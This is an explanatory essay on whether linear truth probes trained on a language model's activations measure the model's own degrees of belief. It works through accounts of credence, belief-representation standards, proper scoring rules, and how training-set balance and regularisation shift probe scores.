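# Reading Probe Outputs as a Language Model's Degrees of Belief

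## Credences, probes and four ways to read a model's confidence

People who rely on text from a large language model want to know how sure the model is of what it produces, and researchers have devised several ways to assign a number to a model's confidence in a claim. One of them is the truth probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a statement and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the statement is to be true. A score of 0.8 could be the model's own degree of belief, or it could be an outside observer's estimate, with the model's internal numbers as the evidence. The difference matters to anyone comparing what a model states with what it holds to be true.

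### Credence and plain belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and usually write it as a number from 0 to 1. Plain belief, also called full belief, has no such scale. A person believes a claim, disbelieves it or suspends judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* illustrates the contrast with Sophia, who believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and believes it more strongly than she believes that Vienna has more people than Budapest.

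In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Elizabeth Jackson says she believes both that she will go to the gym later today and that the sun will rise tomorrow. Her credence in the gym is about 0.8, because her motivation tends to fade as the day goes on, and her credence in the sunrise is about 0.9999. One traditional view defines credence by betting. On this view, someone who will pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Jackson reports that many philosophers have abandoned this definition, though she allows that betting may still be a rough guide to credence. She adds that many now think of credences as states of real people, which can be vague or inconsistent.

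A credence always belongs to someone. Suppose Jackson's credence that she will go to the gym today is 0.8, while a friend who has watched her skip it all month puts the chance at 0.4. The friend's number may well be the better forecast, but it doesn't measure how confident Jackson is.

### From a statement to activations

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Suppose a transformer receives the statement "The city of Agadir is located in Morocco." Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. If each word is one token, the statement has nine tokens, including the full stop. The model then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token.

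These vectors pass through a long series of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations in each layer. First, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Morocco" can include information from "Agadir". Then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. Because information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole statement.

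An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small downloadable model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). A short sentence about a city, nine tokens long, therefore produces 288 activations, or about 1.2 million numbers.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To write text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

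A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. After "The city of Agadir is located in", it might give "Morocco" a probability of only 0.4 because "southern" and "the" could also come next, and both can lead to a true sentence. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, raise this as a major limitation of using a whole sentence's probability to measure confidence, because that probability depends on how a claim is phrased as well as on the claim itself. The architecture has no dedicated place for degrees of belief, so if a model has them, researchers have to find them in the activations or infer them from the output.

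### Truth probes and correctness probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from another model's activations, without access to the text itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out whether someone believes a claim from a brain scan taken while they think about it.

To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements and label each one true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), for example, uses "The city of Mâcon is located in France" as a true statement and "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" as a false one. Researchers then run each statement through the language model, save an activation (commonly the one at the last token of a chosen layer) and fit a classifier that predicts the label from it. The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation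 and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Its weights define a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Some researchers use a small neural network instead. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds and specifies that "true" and "false" in its data describe the statement's relation to the world, regardless of any hidden beliefs the model may have.

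A correctness probe takes its labels from the model's own performance. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, gave six models questions such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" and saved the activation at the question's last token, before the model began its answer. They then marked the model's answer right or wrong. Their probe is the line from the average activation for wrongly answered questions to the average for correctly answered ones, and a new question's score is the position of its activation along that line. This raw score is not a probability, although a further step could map it to the range from 0 to 1. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finer-grained target, the fraction of repeated attempts at a question that the model gets right.

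The distinction goes back at least to Anthropic's 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. It separates P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, from P(IK) ("I know"), the probability that the model can answer a question when no answer has been proposed. Mahaut and colleagues extend the pair to statements and questions in general. A truth probe estimates something like P(True), and a correctness probe estimates something like P(IK).

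The labels matter when a model is mistaken. Suppose a model firmly believes that Agadir is in Algeria. A good correctness probe should give the question "In which country is the city of Agadir located?" a low score, because the model will answer it wrongly. A good truth probe should give the statement "The city of Agadir is located in Morocco" a high score if it is meant to detect truths about the world, but a low score if it is meant to report what the model believes. The usual training labels train a probe only to detect truths. On most simple statements, both purposes call for the same score, because capable models are right about most simple facts.

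### Four readouts of one claim

Probing is one of four common ways to get a confidence number from a language model. The table applies all four to the claim about Agadir, using invented results for an imaginary model.

| Readout | What the model receives | What the researcher computes | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | The statement | The output of a truth probe on the last token's activation | 0.80 |
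| Token probability | The statement and a request to answer "True" or "False" | The probability of "True" as a share of the two words' total | 0.62 |
| Verbal confidence | The statement and a request for a percentage | The number in the reply | 0.95 |
| Sample agreement | The question "In which country is the city of Agadir located?", 20 times | The share of answers that name Morocco | 0.70 |

Suppose the probe's weighted sum over the activation is 1.39. The logistic function, the usual choice for mapping this sum to a value between 0 and 1, gives a probe score of 1 / (1 + e^−1.39), or about 0.80. The model does not have to produce any text, and the researcher does not have to ask it about truth or confidence.

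The token probability comes from the distribution over the next word. Say that "True" gets a probability of 0.31 and "False" 0.19, while the remaining half goes to other openings such as "Yes" or "Agadir". Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula:

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) = 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.19) = 0.62

The division discards the other half of the distribution. It also makes the result depend on how readily the model answers in the requested format. Haller and colleagues put six worked examples before each statement when they take this measurement.

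Verbal confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how confident it is, either as a percentage or as a phrase. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. The invented 95% would fall under "Almost certain". Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that the program draws the reply at random from several possible ones, so the same model might have written 80% on another run.

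Measuring sample agreement requires a question, because a finished statement gives the model nothing to answer, as Mahaut and colleagues note. Suppose 20 runs produce "Morocco" 12 times, "the Kingdom of Morocco" twice, "Algeria" four times and "Tunisia" twice. The researcher groups answers that mean the same thing, which Matta and colleagues do with a language model. Morocco then accounts for 14 of the 20 answers, so the agreement is 0.70.

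That share depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. With x_k as the raw score of token k and T as the temperature, the model's output probability for that token is:

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

If each country is a single token, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises Morocco's probability to 0.91 without changing anything inside the model. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 is the least arbitrary choice, since it is typically the value used in training. Even at that temperature, randomness in sampling differs from uncertainty about where Agadir is. Matta and colleagues call the assumption that the two coincide "sampling faithfulness", and they say this whole family of methods relies on it, usually without stating it.

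This kind of disagreement also occurs in real models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, probes and sample agreement in five Qwen2.5 models and found stated confidence nearly uncorrelated with the other two. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) followed conversations in which a user keeps replying to a model's answer. In one Qwen2.5 model, stated confidence fell as the user kept replying, while the probability of the answer's wording often rose on the same turns.

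### Which number is the model's own?

At most one of the four numbers, 0.80, 0.62, 0.95 and 0.70, can be the imaginary model's degree of belief that Agadir is in Morocco. Its degree of belief may also be some other number, or it may have no degrees of belief at all. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They argue that stated confidence, repeated sampling and token probabilities could all fail to track credences even if models have them.

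Economists can encourage people to report their real credences by paying them for accurate forecasts, but Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a language model cannot receive the money, which may not motivate it anyway. However, researchers can inspect and change every activation in a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. Tracking truth is useful for predicting text, so a model may well mark statements internally as more or less likely to be true and use that mark when it generates text. A probe might find the mark, and some researchers already proceed as if one had. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a statement among a model's beliefs whenever the probe classifies it as true, even if the statement is false.

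But the classifier that returned 0.80 was trained on labels that record where cities are. Its score estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given an activation like this one. Like the friend's estimate about the gym, this is an observer's estimate, and it can be accurate without measuring anyone else's confidence. It can even be well calibrated, so that about 80% of the statements with a score of 0.8 are true. Keeling and Street imagine a model that has desires about propositions, where the strength of those desires happens to correlate with truth. A probe could use the desires to predict truth better than chance, even though they are not beliefs.

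Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise a related problem about a score of 0.5. The model may be unsure, or the probe may be too weak to separate true from false in that part of the activation space, and we can't tell which from an uncalibrated score. A score of 0.80 is ambiguous in the same way. The model might be 80% confident about Agadir, or it might be almost certain and the probe too crude to detect this. The model might also have no opinion, and the probe might be picking up a trace of how often "Agadir" and "Morocco" occur together in text. The classifier can return 0.80 in all three cases, so we can't tell from the score alone which of the four numbers, if any, is the model's own degree of belief.

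## What a number must do to count as a credence

To judge whether 0.80 is the imaginary model's credence about Agadir, we need some idea of what would make it one. Philosophers and economists have long argued about what credences are. Their argument concerns decision theory, which explains an agent's actions by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is and how much the agent values that outcome (its utility).

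### Three accounts of credence

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) gives the example of Franz, who wants coffee, believes that Starbucks has some, and buys a cappuccino there. An economist would write his belief as a probability and his desire as a utility, and would call the purchase rational if no other action had a higher expected utility (the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Mentalists hold that the probability describes a real state of Franz's mind, which helped cause the purchase. Behaviourists hold that it only summarises a pattern in his choices. According to *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015), philosophers are typically mentalists, while economists tend to be behaviourists.

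Behaviourists derive an agent's credences from its preferences using a representation theorem, a kind of result that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. In Savage's version, which Keeling and Street summarise, the agent has preferences among acts, and each act has an outcome in every possible state of the world. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), the agent chooses as if to maximise expected utility, and exactly one set of credences fits those choices. The utilities are also unique, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

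For example, suppose someone can choose between a bet that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and one that pays a dollar if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100. If she prefers the bet on rain when 79 balls are red and the urn when 81 are, her credence in rain is about 0.8, provided that a dollar is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. If it is worth twice as much on a wet day, a credence of two-thirds leads to the same choices. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines cases like this, in which several combinations of credences and utilities determine the same preferences but don't all describe the same psychology. A mentalist can say that only one of these combinations is right, but a behaviourist can appeal only to the preferences.

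*The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* points out that offering a bet can also change the credence it is meant to measure. Suppose someone offers Jackson good odds on her going to the gym today. Her credence that she would go was 0.8 before the offer, but the prospect of winning gives her a new reason to go, so she might accept odds that fit a credence of 0.95.

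Interpretationists take a third view. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Dietrich and List show the appeal of this kind of explanation with the example of a cat that comes to the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. We explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food there. If we let it smell food in the living room, we can predict that it will go there instead, without knowing anything about its neurons.

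A stronger claim, most closely associated with David Lewis and Donald Davidson, is that someone who knew every physical fact about an agent could work out what it believes, desires and means. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute an influential argument that rests on this claim. This matters for language models because researchers already have nearly all the physical facts about them, down to every activation. If Lewis and Davidson are wrong, even those facts might not be enough to determine a model's credences.

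### What each account implies for a probe

For a behaviourist, a probe score is never itself a credence. It might predict the number that a representation theorem would derive from the model's preferences, much as a brain scan might predict a purchase, but there is no such number if the model has no stable preferences.

For an interpretationist, a probe score counts as a credence to the extent that it helps predict what the model does. Suppose the imaginary model can answer "Morocco" to the question about Agadir, gaining 3 points if it is right and losing 7 if it is wrong, or decline to answer for 0 points. If its credence is p, answering has an expected value of 3p − 7(1 − p) = 10p − 7, so it should answer only if p is above 0.7. We would therefore expect it to answer if its credence is the probe score of 0.80, but to decline if its credence is the token probability of 0.62. If the model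 answers, that is some evidence for 0.80, but it isn't decisive, because a model with a credence of 0.62 would also answer if it gave lost points only half their face value. An interpretationist would need to observe many choices with different stakes to tell these possibilities apart.

Only a mentalist can hope that a probe measures the credence itself, and even on that view an activation isn't automatically a mental state. Dietrich and List are mentalists, but they don't think economists should replace beliefs with brain processes. They define mental states by their function, and many different patterns of neural activity can underlie the same belief. If the same holds for language models, a credence could take different forms in layers 12 and 20, or in geography and arithmetic. Failing to find a single truth direction therefore doesn't show that the model lacks credences, and a researcher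 who finds one still has to show that it has the right function.

The accounts therefore call for different evidence, but researchers can start work without choosing one. Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* A number that passed both kinds of test would satisfy most mentalists and interpretationists and give behaviourists a useful predictor.

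### Keeling and Street's three claims

Researchers often write that a model is, say, 80% confident in an answer. Keeling and Street ask whether researchers mean such claims literally, whether the claims could be true, and whether the researchers' methods could establish them.

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers generally mean it literally when they attribute credences to a language model. They argue that researchers attribute confidence in claims such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which is about a film, so the attribution isn't shorthand for the probability of a next token. They also argue that researchers mean more than that they have extracted a number with useful properties, such as calibration, whatever its source. Researchers say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning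 makes sense only if the model's own confidence is something beyond the calibrated number. Keeling and Street also think researchers mean credences in the mentalist's sense, since researchers appeal to stated confidence and repeated answers, whereas a behaviourist would need consistent choices.

Even if researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to language models, they could all be wrong. Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that credences in language models are plausible but unproven. The most promising argument they find is an inference to the best explanation. Some models can navigate a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about where things are would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task.

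Probes strengthen the case a little, because they show that activations contain information about truth. But that information could still come from a desire that correlates with truth. For example, the model might prefer sentences that human raters approve of, and raters might mostly approve of true ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions more generally that a model may not use the information a probe can decode from it.

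Keeling and Street point out that a belief-like state need not be graded. A model might internally tag each statement as true or false, with nothing in between, while unrelated information in the activation partly hides the tag. If four out of five training statements with activations similar to a new statement's were true, a well-fitted probe will return about 0.80 for the new statement. The model's belief is still all-or-nothing, and the 0.80 only measures how hard the tag is to read.

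Keeling and Street's epistemic claim casts doubt on the usual methods of measuring credences. Token probabilities, for example, attach to words, while credences attach to propositions, so researchers need what they call a bridge principle to get from one to the other. The simplest one equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes", but "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative words doesn't account for the probability that goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle". Dividing that sum by the total for affirmative and negative words fixes this, but it ignores "probably" and "perhaps", which express attitudes of their own. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. All these numbers can also change when someone rewords the question.

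Keeling and Street discuss probes only as evidence that models have credences, and omit them from their survey of methods. A probe avoids the problem of synonyms, since it doesn't depend on the model's choice of words. It still needs its own bridge principle to justify the step from "statements with activations like this are true 80% of the time" to "the model is 80% confident".

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

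Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that, if met, could justify reading a probe's output as a credence: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Much of their discussion concerns plain beliefs, but each standard has a version for credences. In 2024 they judged that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, so they proposed looking inside the model for a representation of truth. Smolin and Wilder have since inferred degrees of belief from the choices of more capable models.

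Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on topics where we expect the model to know the answers. If models have beliefs, true ones should help explain why they perform so well. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy by a strictly proper scoring rule, which grades probabilities so that a forecaster expects the best grade only by reporting her actual credence. Checking only whether a score is on the right side of 0.5 would treat 0.51 and 0.99 for a true statement as equally accurate.

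Coherence requires credences to obey the axioms of probability, at least roughly. If the score for "Agadir is in Morocco" is 0.80, the score for its negation should be 0.20. If another claim scores 0.90, the conjunction of the two should score between 0.70 and 0.80. Sentences with the same meaning, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup," should get the same score. The method must also apply to combined sentences, a condition Herrmann and Levinstein call richness.

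Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If true statements lie at one end of a direction for cities and at the opposite end for numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two methods. For credences, uniformity must also require that the same score represent the same degree of confidence in every subject. A probe might rank statements correctly in both subjects and yet return 0.8 both for near-certainty about cities and for mild confidence about numbers. Its scores would then not be comparable across the two subjects.

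The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text, as an agent relies on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone who is going out in the rain and wants to stay dry. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. For a credence, the size of the push should matter too. A fall in credence from 0.95 to 0.85 should leave the advice unchanged, since an umbrella is still the best choice, but a much larger fall should change it.

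### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

The Brier score is the best-known strictly proper rule. Herrmann and Levinstein turn it into a payment. Someone announces a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her actual credence is p, she expects to receive:

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

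She controls only x, which appears only in the last term. That term is zero when x equals p and reduces her expected payment otherwise, so she does best by announcing her actual credence. If her credence is 0.8, she expects 84 cents for announcing 0.8, about 82 cents for announcing 0.95 and 80 cents for claiming to be certain.

Simpler payments don't have this property. Suppose she announces x and receives x dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x dollars if it is false. If her credence is 0.8, she expects 68 cents from announcing 0.8 and 80 cents from announcing 1, so she expects to earn more by exaggerating.

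The Brier payment works on someone who already has a credence, understands the offer and wants as much money as possible on average. Since nobody can pay a language model, developers could instead use the Brier score as a training signal, rewarding the model more when its stated probabilities are more accurate. But training changes the model, which might learn to report a confidence it already had or might learn a new habit of writing numbers that fit the training questions. The second outcome is a version of the calibrated imitation that Keeling and Street describe.

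Applying a proper scoring rule to a probe doesn't solve the problem either. When researchers fit a probe by minimising its Brier score against true-or-false labels, they adjust only the probe's weights, so the rule creates no incentive for the language model to disclose anything. The fitted probe gives the observer the best estimate of truth that this kind of probe can make from the activations.

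### Does accuracy beg the question?

Under the accuracy standard, a probe that misreports a model's credences can score better than one that reports them perfectly. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in each of a set of claims, but only 70% of them are true. A perfect readout of its credences would return 0.95 every time. Its average squared error (the usual form of the Brier score, where lower is better) would be 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. A probe that returned 0.70 every time would score 0.21, even though 0.70 is an observer's estimate of how likely each claim is to be true, not the model's credence.

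To avoid this, Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only where we have good reason to expect the model to be right. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, rather than the speaker's views on monetary policy. She assumes that the speaker is mostly right about these matters and uses this to work out what the words mean. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. Once the interpreter understands the language, she can discover that the speaker has false beliefs about other things. Similarly, researchers could identify a model's representation of truth on easy claims and then use it to find the model's mistakes.

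They also considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, which would be fairer to a model with misleading training data. They rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading much of the internet. They allowed that this standard might suit models trained on specially constructed data.

Their reply shows that accuracy need not beg the question, but the other standards are still needed. On easy claims, the labels "true", "believed by the model", "easy to verify online" and "accepted by most Westerners" all coincide. If a model firmly believes that Agadir is in Algeria, two probes could agree on every easy claim, yet one could give "The city of Agadir is located in Morocco" a score of 0.9 and the other a score of 0.1. They would be equally accurate on the easy claims, and accuracy on this claim would favour the first probe, which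 misreports the model's belief. Coherence doesn't help much either, because what most Westerners believe may be about as consistent as what the model believes. (Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier work had already found probes that were accurate on their own data but failed on negated sentences.) The best evidence would be what the model does when it has to rely on Agadir's location, for instance when it plans a trip there.

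The four standards may not all be necessary. Herrmann and Levinstein don't present them as a definition of belief, and they acknowledge that many accounts of belief require no internal representation at all. Smolin and Wilder also leave open whether belief requires one. Uniformity is the easiest standard to give up. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it makes a representation easier for researchers to find and interpret. They accept that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense. Use is much harder to give up. Mentalists and interpretationists could not count a state as a credence if it made no difference to anything the model did, and behaviourists would have no reason to posit such a state.

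All four standards come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for meeting them. This seems right for coherence, since people's credences aren't perfectly coherent either. But it also means a representation could be very accurate even though the model hardly uses it, and the standards include no rule for weighing accuracy against use. Reporting how a probe score does on each standard is more informative than combining the results into a single verdict.

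### Five tests for a probe score

Herrmann and Levinstein mostly consider a model's beliefs at a single moment and leave open what should happen when it receives new information. Responding to evidence is central to what credences do, so it needs a test. A graded scale and a unique value also need their own tests, because a probe can produce graded outputs from an all-or-nothing belief, and different readouts of the same claim can disagree. With coherence and use, that makes five tests.

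| Test | What a probe score must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Graded scale | Rise with the model's confidence, with 0.8 marking the same degree of confidence for every statement |
| Uniqueness | Stay about the same when researchers change the probe, the layer or the wording for equally good alternatives |
| Coherence | Obey the laws of probability across a claim, its negation and its combinations with other claims |
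| Response to evidence | Move in the right direction, and by about the right amount, when the prompt contains relevant evidence |
| Influence on decisions | Measure a state that changes the model's choices, in combination with what is at stake |

Calibration is missing from the table because an outside observer's forecast can be calibrated too.

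## How a probe turns an activation into a number

The five tests apply to a number that a researcher has computed. The invented score for Agadir, 0.80, came from a weighted sum of 1.39. The activation in that sum comes from the model, but the researcher has to fit the weights, and the score depends on the many choices she makes in fitting them.

### From labelled statements to a score

The researcher starts by collecting statements. For each city on a list of large cities, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote one true and one false statement about its location. They chose the countries for the false statements at random, in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been true more often than average, and a probe could have relied on that word.

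She then chooses a layer and a token. Marks and Tegmark chose theirs by swapping activations in Llama-2-13B. They gave the model a prompt ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. In some layers, replacing the activation at the statement's last word or full stop made the model more likely to label the statement "TRUE". Activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word, whatever the truth value, and Marks and Tegmark used the full stop, at layer 15.

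Others try several layers and keep the one that best separates true from false. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared every fifth layer of a much larger Llama model, chose layer 33, and averaged the activations over a statement's tokens. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the best layer was 14, 16 or 18 in three models of similar size.

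Write h for the activation, w for the weights (one for each number in h) and b for a constant called the intercept. The score is then:

z = w·h + b

score = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, and σ is the logistic function. The number z is the logarithm of the odds corresponding to the score. A z of 0 means even odds and a score of 0.5, and Agadir's z of 1.39 means odds of 4 to 1.

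Most researchers find w and b by logistic regression, in which a computer adjusts them to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this version:

loss = −(1/N) Σ_i [y_i log σ(z_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − σ(z_i))] + α‖w‖²

N is the number of training sentences. For a truth probe, the label y_i is 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false. A true statement adds 0.22 to the sum if the probe outputs 0.8 for it, 0.69 if the probe outputs 0.5 and 4.6 if it outputs 0.01. Like the Brier score, this logarithmic score is strictly proper. The last term penalises large weights, which is called regularisation, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

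Marks and Tegmark's alternative, the mass-mean probe, needs no search. Its weights point from the average activation of the false statements, μ₀, to the average activation of the true ones, μ₁:

score = σ((μ₁ − μ₀)·h)

For new statements of the same kind as the training statements, they add a correction:

score = σ((μ₁ − μ₀)·S⁻¹h)

S is a covariance matrix, which records how much activations vary along each direction among statements with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. In both versions, Marks and Tegmark subtract the average activation and leave out the intercept.

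Some probes produce a probability only after a second fitting step. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses a support vector machine to find a boundary between true and false statements, then fits a curve that converts a statement's position relative to the boundary into a number from 0 to 1.

### When the score is exactly a probability

Under certain conditions, a probe's score is exactly the probability that a statement is true given its activation. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of true and false statements in the training set. By Bayes' theorem:

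P(true | h) / P(false | h) = [p(h | true) / p(h | false)] × (π₁ / π₀)

The ratio in square brackets, the likelihood ratio, compares how common an activation like h is among true and among false statements. Suppose the activations in each group follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with different means but the same covariance matrix S. The density of each group is then proportional to:

exp(−½ (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ))

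When we take the logarithm of the ratio, the term −½hᵀS⁻¹h cancels because it is the same for both groups. What remains is linear in h, as Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, write out:

log-odds = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀS⁻¹h − ½(μ₁ᵀS⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀS⁻¹μ₀) + log(π₁/π₀)

The first term is w·h, and the other two make up the intercept b. The weights w are those of the corrected mass-mean probe. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction in this case, given unlimited data.

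Suppose an activation h is a single number, with a mean of 1 for true statements, a mean of −1 for false ones and a variance of 1 in both groups. The formula reduces to 2h + log(π₁/π₀). If half the training statements are true, the last term is zero, and an activation of 0.69 gives log-odds of 1.38 and a score of 0.80.

Real activations fit these assumptions only roughly. Lee and colleagues compared factual with hallucinated text in three models and three datasets, and statistical tests rejected the Gaussian shape in all nine model-dataset pairs. A probe based on the Gaussian formula, with a correction for noisy estimates of S, also ranked the texts less well than logistic regression, with an average AUROC of 0.920 against 0.952. AUROC measures ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

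Logistic regression does not need the Gaussian assumption. As *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) explains, it assumes that the log-odds are linear in the activation and fits the weights directly. The score is an exact probability only if that assumption holds. Even then, it is the probability that a statement drawn from the researcher's collection is true, given that the statement produced this activation.

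### The share of true statements in the training set

Suppose that activations close to Agadir's occur for 4% of true statements and 1% of false ones. A researcher who trains a probe on 500 true and 500 false statements finds 20 true statements and 5 false ones near that activation, so a well-fitted probe returns 20/25, or 0.80. If she trains it on 200 true and 800 false statements instead, she finds 8 of each, and the probe returns 0.50.

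The model receives the same sentence and computes the same activation in both cases. Only the probe's intercept differs, because log(π₁/π₀) has fallen from 0 to log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, which exactly cancels the earlier 1.39. With 90% true statements, the same activation would score 0.97.

For an outside observer, this dependence is useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a diagnostic classifier during an outbreak, when the same symptoms should lead to a higher probability of disease. Davis (2020), in *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors*, describes how to update a classifier without retraining it, by recovering the likelihoods from its output and applying Bayes' theorem with the new shares. In odds form:

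new odds = old odds × (new π₁/π₀) / (old π₁/π₀)

A credence shouldn't depend on the proportion of true statements in a researcher's dataset. Jackson's confidence that the sun will rise tomorrow doesn't fall when someone adds that claim to a list of mostly false statements she has never seen. A language model might have its own estimate of how often statements are true, perhaps from its training text, but π₁ and π₀ in the formula come from counting the researcher's labels.

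Other recipes treat an unbalanced training set differently. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's mean-difference probe places its 0.5 point midway between the average scores of true and false statements, whatever their proportions. In the single-number example, this gives Agadir 0.80 even if only 20% of the training statements are true. If a recipe instead subtracts the training average and leaves out the intercept, the extra false statements raise Agadir's score. They pull the average down to −0.6, and the corrected mass-mean score becomes σ(2 × (0.69 + 0.6)), or 0.93. The same activation and unbalanced data therefore give 0.50, 0.80 or 0.93, depending on the recipe. Marks and Tegmark avoid this problem because about half the statements in their training sets are true.

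### Stretching and shrinking the scale

Regularisation also moves scores. Take a simpler training set in which every true statement has an activation of 1 and every false one has −1, in equal numbers. The intercept is 0, and minimising the loss above gives these results:

| Penalty α | Fitted weight | Score at h = 0.5 | Score at h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 2.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
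| 0.001 | 4.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

All three probes classify every training statement correctly and rank new statements in the same order. Their scores differ only in how far they lie from 0.5.

Without a penalty, there is no best weight when the training data are separable, meaning that a flat boundary can put all the true statements on one side and all the false ones on the other. A larger weight always reduces the loss further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights then grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps, while their direction converges. In the example, 100 steps of size 1 give a score of about 0.91 at h = 0.5, and 10,000 steps give about 0.99, so a score close to 1 may only reflect longer training.

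Separable data are common in this work. If a training set has fewer statements than an activation has numbers, a flat boundary can almost always separate the labels, even random ones. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements, while an activation in Llama-2-7B, the smallest model they studied, has 4,096 numbers.

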